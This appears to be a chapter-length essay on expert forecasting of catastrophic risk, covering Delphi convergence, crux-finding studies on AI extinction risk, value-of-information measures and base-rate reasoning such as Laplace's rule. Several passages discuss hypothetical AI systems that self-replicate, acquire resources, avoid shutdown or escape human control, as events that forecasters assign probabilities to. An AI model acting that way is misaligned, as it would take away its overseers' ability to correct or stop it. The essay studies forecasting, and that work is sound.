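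Experts' average estimates can move closer together when they act as evaluators, who weigh all the models, instead of proponents, who each defend one. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million. Two proponents who each report their own model differ by a factor of 100. If they become evaluators, and each gives 70% of the weight to their preferred model and 30% to the other, their average estimates differ by a factor of only about 2.3. Both models remain in the final result, so readers can still see the original disagreement.

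The US Department of Energy used a similar process for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury nuclear waste near some small, geologically young volcanoes. Ten experts attended workshops and field trips, then estimated the chance that rising magma would break into the repository. The 1996 report weighted their answers equally. The combined mean was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, and the 90% range ran from 0.054 to 4.9 in 100 million, a factor of about 90.

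That range includes each expert's uncertainty as well as the differences between experts, so it isn't directly comparable with the spread of single estimates in a forecasting tournament. It is still striking given that the experts could map and date the region's past eruptions. Discussion helped them express their uncertainty in a usable form but didn't remove it.

Federal rules let the department leave out events with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million, and that cut-off fell inside the experts' range. The mean was above it, so volcanic activity stayed in the safety assessment. If the organisers had pressed the experts to settle on one number, officials could not have seen how close the decision was.

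### Narrowing without learning

Dalkey found at RAND that estimates converge in most Delphi experiments, so convergence is weak evidence of what a particular panel has learned. *DELPHI CRITIQUE* called the method's results "manipulated group suggestion" and argued that the opinions of experts and laypeople were usually indistinguishable.

Even mild deference to the group can make estimates converge sharply. Suppose a panel starts with the RAND experts' range of 50 to 5,000, and its members can see the group's average on a logarithmic scale. If everyone moves 36% of the way towards that average on the same scale between one questionnaire and the next, the highest of their fifth answers will be only about twice the lowest, as in the original experiment, even if nobody learns anything about bombs or factories.

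In that example, the differences between members disappear, but the group's average and its error stay the same. A reader who sees only the final round may mistake the narrow range for precision, when the first round better reflected what the panel knew.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. They paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to factual questions about subjects such as crime and geography. The students answered each question five times, and between rounds some saw their group's average answer, some saw every answer in the group, and others saw neither.

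Students who saw other people's answers converged and became more confident, but the group's estimate didn't become reliably more accurate. The comparison with students who didn't see them shows that the convergence didn't come just from answering the same question repeatedly. Because the students exchanged only numbers, while most Delphi panels also exchange reasons, the experiment can't show that a full Delphi procedure would do equally badly.

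Dropout can also make a panel look more united. Suppose 80 people put a risk at 5% and 20 put it at 50%. If half of the second group tire of being in the minority and leave, the mean falls from 14% to 10% and the standard deviation falls by about a fifth, although nobody has changed an answer. In the 2025 AI panel, 58 of the 272 experts (21%) didn't complete all three rounds.

Other panels have lost far more members. *Continued Vigilance* describes a Delphi study of how hospitals should prepare for biological emergencies, in which 117 of the 228 experts contacted answered the first round and only 65 answered the second. Busy people may drop out for reasons unrelated to their opinions, which would leave the spread of answers about the same. Organisers can check by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

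Large panels protect less against error than their size suggests if the members rely on the same sources. Averaging largely cancels out independent errors. But if every pair of members' errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging estimates from 214 people, the number who completed the AI panel, is only about as accurate as averaging two independent estimates. Some correlation will exist before the first round because specialists in a small field read the same papers, and feedback can increase it by drawing attention to the same few arguments.

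### When discussion improves accuracy

Convergence can also come from people correcting their mistakes. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Many of those experiments used students and questions with answers in an almanac, so they are weaker evidence about experts estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

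One explanation is that people who know less are more willing to change their answers. Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and five people say 90, 100, 110, 300 and 400. Their average is 200. If the last two realise that they were guessing and lower their answers to 150 and 200, the average drops to 130, so the panel has both converged and become more accurate.

The same process can go wrong if the well-informed members are in the minority. Suppose the five people start at 90, 100, 300, 350 and 400, for an average of 248, and the first two are the well-informed ones. If they lose confidence and both move to 250, the panel again converges, but its average rises to 310. Researchers can look up the answer to an almanac question and check whether the average moved closer to it. They can't do that for the probability of extinction, and confidence is a poor guide to who knows most.

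In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made a crowd's estimates more accurate. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

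In that experiment, people could explain how they had reached a number, and listeners could tell a calculation from a guess. Someone might estimate the tower's height by comparing it with a building they knew. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others. The students in Zurich had neither advantage, because they saw only numbers and everyone in a session could influence everyone else.

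Some parts of a catastrophe forecast resemble the Eiffel Tower question. A biologist can tell a group how long it takes to produce a vaccine, and an engineer can explain what a power cut would do to a water system. Members of a small group may well improve each other's estimates of such things. The chance that a government will lose control of an AI system is harder to estimate this way, because nobody has a similar case with a known probability to compare it with.

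The mixed teams in the 2022 tournament resembled the Buenos Aires design fairly closely, but they were more than twice as large, relied mostly on written comments and didn't have to agree on an answer. Nobody has tested whether separate groups of five, talking face to face, would reach similar probabilities of catastrophe.

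## The search for shared cruxes

The sceptical and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. If opponents agreed on what an answer would mean, they could wait for it instead of repeating their arguments. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, but even the best question they tested would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

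### Cruxes and red flags

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the final outcome. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked possible cruxes by how much the answer would change the estimate on average, weighting each answer by how likely the person thought it was. An alarming event can therefore rank low if the person thinks it is unlikely.

A "red flag" was an event that would sharply raise someone's estimate, however unlikely it was. One example was an AI system causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by an event ten times worse. If both happened by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so most sceptics expect to have learned almost nothing from it by 2030. Such events are therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement, though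 governments should still watch for them.

### Value of information

Let U be an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and C the event described in a possible crux question. Participants estimated the chance of C, and the chance of U if C happened. The organisers then calculated the chance of U if C didn't happen, using the rule that a person's current estimate of U must equal the average of their estimates with and without C, weighted by how likely they think C is.

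To measure the change from an old estimate *q* to a new one *p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the average improvement in a person's logarithmic score from replacing *q* with *p*, if *p* is right. The value of information (VOI) averages it over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U)).

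The most informative question possible is U itself, since its answer would take the person to 0% or 100%. Its value, for someone with estimate *p*, is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

"Percent of maximum" is a question's VOI divided by this figure. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each about as informative as the typical participant's own best question. The scores below use base-10 logarithms.

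| | Person at 25% | Person at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum possible value | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The first person would cut their estimate by three-quarters if the event happened, yet the question scores only 5% of the maximum. That maximum is a very high standard, because it represents knowing in advance whether the catastrophe will occur. A question with a low percentage might therefore still change someone's mind considerably.

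Dividing by the maximum also changes which questions look important. The organisers chose a logarithmic measure partly because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But without the division, the change from 15% to 18% scores almost nine times as high as the other. As a percentage of the maximum, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% scores about six times as high.

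### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much an answer should change the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, the study defines their disagreement as

D(*a*, *b*) = K(*a*, *b*) + K(*b*, *a*),

which equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

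VOD = D now − [*w* × D if C + (1 − *w*) × D if not C].

Here *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, which should bring the two closer together, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, which should move them further apart. Dividing VOD by the current disagreement gives its percent of maximum.

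Suppose one person puts the probability of AI-caused extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. They could expect learning whether the growth occurred to remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

A convergent crux requires opponents to disagree about how likely the event is. If they assign it the same probability, each person's later estimates average out to their current one, so the expected gap in percentage points can't shrink, and neither can the study's measure. Opponents who want to converge by 2030 therefore need an event whose likelihood they disagree about now but whose outcome they would interpret in much the same way.

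### From 250 ideas to one leading question

Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent around ten minutes on each. The organisers then chose four questions for longer forecasts, which took about an hour each. Three of these questions were versions of the quick ones. One of the four, on economic growth, wouldn't resolve until 2070.

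The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would find that leading AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Counting both its quick and longer versions, this question was the most convergent for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents. The next best was the most convergent for only seven.

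Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, the sceptic Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

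The compromise chance was 22%, and the organisers reported that the expected gap would fall from 22.7 points to 21.5. They appear to have applied the 5.35% fall in D to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, a fall of about one point.

Even that small fall depends on whose forecast is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's forecast of 31.5% and falls to 20.9 under Blake's 15%. Yael has no reason to expect the question to bring them closer, because her current estimate already allows for both answers. The organisers' figure is what someone halfway between Yael and Blake would expect.

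The gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates would shrink only if evaluators don't find the abilities, because Yael would then become less worried. If evaluators do find them, the gap would grow, since Yael would raise her estimate by almost eight points and Blake's would hardly change.

Blake was an atypical sceptic on this question. The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if the abilities were found. The median concerned estimate would then be 25%. The gap between the medians would narrow only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points, but the log-odds gap would fall from 5.8 to 3.5.

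Concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One would raise their forecast by 10 percentage points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators were good enough to spot the problem by 2030, and some thought the two effects might cancel out. As a result, the question would bring many pairs' forecasts closer together but move a few further apart.

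### What each group wanted to know

The table gives median answers for some of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so a group's three numbers may not describe one consistent forecaster.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: % of max. VOI | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: % of max. VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
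| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% | 1.15% |
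| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 21% | 0% | 10% | 0.10% | 0% |

Each group's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. After that, the concerned group's most important questions were about war between major powers and whether researchers could make AI reliably follow human intentions. The sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technology would advance, whether AI would interfere in an election and whether developers would have to shut down an AI that sought power.

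Rosenberg and colleagues ranked each group's questions by absolute value of information and found no overlap between the two top fives. They concluded that investigating one group's uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other. When the questions are ranked by percent of maximum instead, the evaluators' question is in both top fives, and is second for the sceptics. The groups had few cruxes in common on either ranking.

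The rankings were also noisy. The organisers repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from each group's answers to see how much the order depended on who had taken part. For the sceptics, most of the differences below the top few questions looked like chance. Even their top-ranked question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median person in both groups: faster US economic growth, AI-written academic articles and popular apps, compulsory testing, a partisan split over AI, and two measures of instrumental convergence. More than half of each group thought US growth averaging 4% would be uninformative about catastrophe. Some pointed out that growth had been that fast before, so it wouldn't necessarily reflect a dramatic change in AI.

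The testing question shows that a disagreement about the near future need not explain a disagreement about catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was an 80% chance that the US government would require testing, and the sceptics' was 10%. Yet the typical person in either group wouldn't change their estimate of catastrophe whether or not the government required it.

### Questions that would increase disagreement

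The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, started with an estimate of 30% and gave the event a 20% chance. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if it happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave the event a 1% chance and would keep an estimate of one in a billion either way.

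Their compromise chance for the event was about 5%, so Riley would most likely become slightly more worried while Claire didn't move. The expected gap rises from 30 to about 33 percentage points. As with Yael, Riley's own forecast implies no expected change. The predicted divergence comes from giving weight to Claire's view that the researchers almost certainly won't change their minds.

The two groups also diverged on the question about economic growth, which was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median chance was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. An additional reason for the divergence was that participants disagreed about whether such growth would be bad news.

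Ten of the 22 said growth that fast would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four expected no change. Some thought it would prove AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had managed to control powerful AI. Both sides of the debate included people who would raise their estimates and people who would lower them, so learning the answer would partly change who disagreed with whom instead of ending the disagreement.

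### How much a sceptic can expect to change

A forecaster who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1% or higher. If they assigned a 20% chance, those cases alone would bring their average future estimate to at least 0.2%, twice their current estimate, when the two should be equal. In general, a forecaster whose estimate is *p* can't consistently assign more than a *p*/*r* chance to later holding an estimate of *r* or higher.

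During the project, one sceptic who had put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised that the current forecast might therefore be too low, and decided to raise it tenfold.

The limit explains why a good crux for the sceptics was hard to find, but the median sceptic gave the evaluators' finding only a 1% chance, when the limit for an event that raised their estimate to 1% was 10%. If they had accepted the concerned group's 25% chance and still thought the finding would mean a 1% risk, their current estimate should have been at least 0.25%.

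The organisers also calculated how much the sceptics would learn if the concerned group was right about how likely each event was. For the evaluators' question, the sceptics' median value of information rose about 120-fold. The sceptics would consider such a finding important, but they were confident that it wouldn't occur.

The rule leaves concerned participants much more room to lower their estimates. Someone at 25% can follow it and still expect about a 75% chance of later holding an estimate of 1% or less, provided they would otherwise become almost certain of catastrophe. None of the questions came close to splitting the typical concerned participant's later estimates this sharply.

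### Trees of conditional questions

The institute also tested whether interviews could produce better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) report interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. For a series of successive dates, interviewees named events that would change their estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the sequence had happened.

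The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters judged. To see whether the interviews had helped, the researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

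The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and society would fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.34% of the maximum. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55%. The best popular question, whether researchers would solve the alignment of very advanced AI, scored only 0.28%.

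The comparison favoured the interviews because people usually forecast popular questions because they find them interesting, not as signs of extinction risk. The scores are also averages across eight people, so they can't be compared directly with the medians from the 2023 study. Still, the scores support the view that asking experts what would change their minds is better than relying on whatever forecasters already discuss.

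McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that experts and superforecasters valued different questions. Both groups learned most from questions about concrete harm, but experts also valued questions about alignment. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could have come from either their training or their views on risk. The study measured what each group would learn and did not test whether opponents would converge.

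Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, even though the instructions asked for plausible ones. This is the same confusion between cruxes and red flags, and the researchers thought their interview technique may have encouraged it. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting.

### Why no question closed the gap

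The two groups may have no strong crux in common. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that people who disagree this much probably don't share a single question that would be expected to bring them together, because if they did, they would already disagree less. The example of explosive growth shows that this isn't true in general, but opponents at 0.1% and 25% would need to disagree about the crux event almost as strongly as they disagree about catastrophe. The study tested too few questions to rule out such an event.

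The deadline is a more specific possible explanation. In 2023, participants were choosing questions that would resolve within seven years to predict an outcome up to 77 years away, and many sceptics didn't expect dangerous AI until after 2100. For the concerned group, the growth question for 2070 scored 8.93% of the maximum for informativeness, far more than any question for 2030. But it was also strongly divergent, so later deadlines would probably help people learn more without necessarily bringing them closer to agreement.

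Poor wording weakened some questions. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but neither learned anything from the two questions directly about it. One concerned participant thought researchers could easily produce a demonstration that met the criteria. Another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who judged the result. The evaluators' question, which covered some of the same ideas but named more specific abilities, was much more informative.

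The forecasts also changed when people had more time. On the quick version of the question about two AI disasters, the median concerned participant would put catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. On the longer version, this fell to 17%, so the disasters went from raising the forecast to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With forecasts this unstable, the organisers could easily have missed a good crux or promoted a weak one. Picking each person's best question from more than 30 also favours answers that scored well by chance, so the typical best scores of 5% and 10% are probably too high.

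Single questions might also miss the combined effect of several events. If ten questions each independently removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. But a finding that AI can avoid shutdown would probably make several of the other worrying events more likely, so their effects would overlap. The organisers didn't ask for estimates that assumed several answers at once. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that most of the very best questions combine conditions, and many of their interviewees' questions did.

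Combining questions can't remove the limit on what sceptics expect to learn, because that limit applies to everything that happens by 2030. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% must still see at least a 90% chance that it will stay below 1%. A combination could do more to lower the concerned group's estimates, if several of the dangers they expected failed to appear.

Finally, participants may have imagined different events from the same words. An AI that avoids shutdown might rent servers under several accounts, or it might break into secure data centres and resist a government's attempts to stop it. One sceptic said the evaluators might find the abilities only in a weak form, and that an AI could have them without using them to harm anyone. A concerned participant who imagined the more dangerous version would react more strongly than the sceptic, even if the two would respond in the same way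 to the same event.

In discussing the 2023 study, the essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and suggests borrowing another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. Opponents could try this with the evaluators' question by listing several versions of the finding, then estimating how likely each was and what it would mean. Any remaining disagreement about the same concrete version could not be due to the wording.

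## Base rates against causal mechanisms

Two forecasters can agree on exactly what a dangerous AI would do and still use different methods to estimate how likely that is. One asks how often anything like it has happened before, and the other works through how it could happen. Rosenberg and colleagues observed this difference in 2023. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. If nothing can show which method is better, further discussion may never bring the estimates together.

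### A course that took eight years

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information about the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from distributional information about the outcomes of similar cases, such as how well novels usually sell. It argues that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Writers and scientists, for example, keep underestimating how long a project will take despite having missed many earlier deadlines.

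Kahneman had recently made this mistake himself. In 1976 he was helping to write a course on decision making for Israeli schools, and he asked everyone on the team to estimate how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. The expert said about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He added that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team ignored the forecast and finished about eight years later.

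Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage. They called the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman said in a later McKinsey Quarterly article that the second forecast's accuracy was surely a fluke and proved nothing by itself. He defended the outside view on general grounds, with the condition that "the reference class is properly chosen".

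### Where base rates do well

The best evidence for base rates comes from large building projects. According to *The outside view*, an online chapter on decision making, planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51%. Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of past projects, which planners have used to adjust forecasts for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh Tram. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended using this method alongside traditional forecasts.

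Base rates also protect against overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies that asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature didn't make this error. They had seen similar conditions many times and soon learned whether each forecast was right.

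Kahneman and Tversky recommended making a forecast from the details of a case, then moving it toward the average for similar cases, and moving it further when the outcome is less predictable. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the corrected forecast retains 60% of the difference from the average, which gives 8,800 copies.

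This method needs an average for similar cases and a measure of how well people predict them. Forecasters of human extinction have neither. Kahneman and Tversky themselves wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant statistics, because the outcomes that would supply them are also in the distant future.

### One case, many classes

Even with good statistics, a forecaster has to choose which ones to use. Suppose a 55-year-old smoker who runs marathons wants to know his chance of a heart attack. Smokers and marathon runners have different rates. His doctor could look for marathon runners of his age who smoke, but there may be too few to give a reliable rate. Adding his diet, job and family history would eventually narrow the group to him alone.

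In philosophy, the difficulty of choosing which group should supply a base rate is called the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But suppose a doctor's patient is 55, smokes and runs, and there are good figures for smokers of 55 and for runners of 55 but none for people who are both. Reichenbach's rule doesn't help, because neither class is narrower than the other. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same difficulty with books. A new novel can be compared with all novels, novels on its subject or its author's earlier work, and the closest comparison may contain only two or three books.

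Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, not just those that define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probability as only a degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, because people still need to know which facts about the world should constrain their beliefs.

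### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To turn that record into a probability, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *S* times in *N* trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next trial as

(*S* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if one starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 81 years without nuclear use, it gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. The table shows how other choices change the answer.

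| Choice | Chance of nuclear use in the next year |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 81 years since 1945 | 1.2% |
| The same, but counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use | 2.4% |
| Starting after the Cuban missile crisis (64 years) | 1.5% |
| Starting after the Soviet Union's collapse (about 35 years) | 2.7% |
| Starting in 1945 with a prior of 10% for the first year | 1.1% |
| Starting in 1945 with a prior of 1% for the first year | 0.6% |
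| Starting in 1945 with a prior of 0.1% for the first year | 0.09% |

The last three rows address a criticism in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, another LessWrong post. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, which the post criticizes as much too high. It suggests replacing the 50% with a figure from another reference class, such as how often all-out war has begun between the two most powerful countries. If that figure is *x*, one simple version of the rule gives a probability of 1/(*N* + 1/*x*) after *N* years without nuclear use.

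The highest figure in the table is about 30 times the lowest, although all the forecasters use the same history. Some of their choices are harder to defend than others. A forecaster who drops the Cold War because it was unusually dangerous gets a higher estimate, but only because the remaining record is shorter. A prior of 0.1% would have been strange in 1945, just after the United States had used two bombs. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, advise against counting an event that forecasters used to choose the start of the record, which rules out the 2.4% estimate. Without these three rows, the estimates run from 0.6% to 1.5%.

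Sevilla and Erdil were mainly concerned with the choice of time unit. If a region has had no earthquakes for ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one when a trial is a decade, but 52% when a trial is a year. Their own formula doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without an event, it gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) that one will happen in the next *t* years. For nuclear use next year this is 1/82, again about 1.2%, because the record is long enough that the choice of unit makes little difference.

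#### From one year to 2100

The choice of method matters more over longer periods. If the chance were 1.2% every year, the chance of nuclear use in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 would be 59%. Laplace's rule gives 47%, because it lowers the yearly estimate after each year without nuclear use. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* suspected that many published long-run estimates are too high because forecasters applied the same yearly figure across decades instead of lowering it.

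These figures cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, including one that destroys a single military base. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among experts. If the chance of nuclear use is 47%, the superforecasters' median implies that nuclear use would lead to such a catastrophe about one time in twelve, and the experts' median implies about one time in six. The record since 1945 can't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

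#### Counting crises

A forecaster who wants more data can count crises and false alarms instead of years. Suppose a historian lists 60 incidents since 1945 that could have led to nuclear use, or 0.74 a year. The yearly risk is 0.74% if each had a 1% chance of escalating, and 0.07% if each had a 0.1% chance. At 5% the yearly risk would be 3.7%, but the chance of getting through all 60 safely would have been only about 5%.

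The list therefore gives some reason to reject very high estimates, but very little reason to reject low ones. It also adds less information than it seems to. If the forecaster has no other evidence about escalation and applies Laplace's rule to the 60 incidents, each gets a 1.6% chance of escalating, and the yearly risk is again 1.2%. To get a different answer, the forecaster has to judge how close the incidents came to war, and the base rate then depends on a causal mechanism involving commanders, warning systems and procedures.

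### What survivors can't observe

However high the risk of extinction has been, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived. This observer selection effect might make past survival useless as evidence that the risk is low.

The effect depends on how many people an event kills. Suppose half of a large number of possible histories contain a war. If the war kills 10% of humanity, a person chosen at random from everyone left alive across these histories has a 53% chance of living in a peaceful one, so survivors get a nearly accurate impression of how common the war is. If it kills 90%, the chance rises to 91%, and if it kills everyone, to 100%. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore good evidence about limited nuclear use, which would have left most people alive to record it.

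Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival so far is evidence that the risk of extinction has been low. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival favours the view that the risk has been low.

The dispute over observer selection makes little difference to forecasts about technology, because the record is so short. Suppose, generously, that human inventions have been able to cause extinction for three centuries. Humanity would have had a 51% chance of surviving that long if the risk were 20% per century, and a 99.7% chance if it were 0.1%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about two if it counts in full as evidence, and favours neither if observer selection removes all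 its value. The odds of extinction under the two figures differ by a factor of 250, so the gap stays large either way.

The record for natural risks is much longer, and scientists can check it against evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon and the fossils of other species.

### A new technology or a new species

Forecasters disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. The sceptics in 2023 thought rapid extinction unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. A natural reference class here is major technologies, none of which has ended humanity. The concerned group compared advanced AI to a more intelligent species. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they pointed out that the arrival of humans was often followed by the extinction of less intelligent animals, including large mammals on most continents.

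Neither reference class directly gives the groups' forecasts. If none of 30 major technologies has ended humanity, Laplace's rule gives a 3% chance that the next one will. To reach 0.1%, a sceptic would need a list of about 1,000 technologies. The length of the list depends on choices such as whether to count electricity once or to count the motor, the telegraph and the light bulb separately. Most entries on the longer list would also be technologies that nobody expected to be dangerous, such as the zip fastener. The sceptics could reasonably start below Laplace's figure, but they would then be relying on a judgement about how technologies cause harm.

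The species class has the same weakness, since its extinction rate depends on which species are counted. Australia lost most of its large mammals after people arrived, while Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer, and rats and pigeons did well. The rate also depends on the time allowed, since many of these extinctions took centuries or longer and the forecasters' deadline was 2100. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out, so people can argue usefully about the rate within a class even if they disagree about which class to use.

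The sceptics also questioned what the comparison implies about motives. Blake, the sceptic who had debated a moderator on the forum, noted that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants could reply that humans wiped out many animals without trying to, by hunting for food or clearing land. AI also differs from a rival species, because people build it and can choose some of its properties, and from earlier technologies, which couldn't make plans of their own.

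### Multiplying the steps

When forecasters turn from base rates to mechanisms, the sceptics mostly stress how many conditions must be met for disaster to occur, since an AI must become powerful enough, acquire a dangerous goal, escape control and then kill nearly everyone. The concerned participants often argue instead that safety depends on many conditions, because researchers must solve the technical problem, companies must use the solution, governments must stop reckless competitors, and all of this must continue for decades.

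Research on planning supports both calculations. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a building opens on time only if there are no strikes, no late deliveries and no unusual weather. If there are ten independent problems with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is 40%, and people tend to underestimate this combined chance. The finding suggests that sceptics are too optimistic if safety is the plan that has to succeed, and that the concerned group underestimates how much could go wrong for the AI if disaster is the plan. Some sceptics similarly expected powerful AI to arrive late because most technologies do.

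The right calculation depends on how the safeguards are connected. A parachute jump goes well only if several pieces of equipment all work. In a building with smoke alarms, sprinklers and fire escapes, people usually die in a fire only if several protections fail together. A forecaster who thinks AI safety is like the parachute jump will multiply the probabilities of the conditions for safety, while one who thinks it is like the building will multiply the probabilities of the conditions for disaster.

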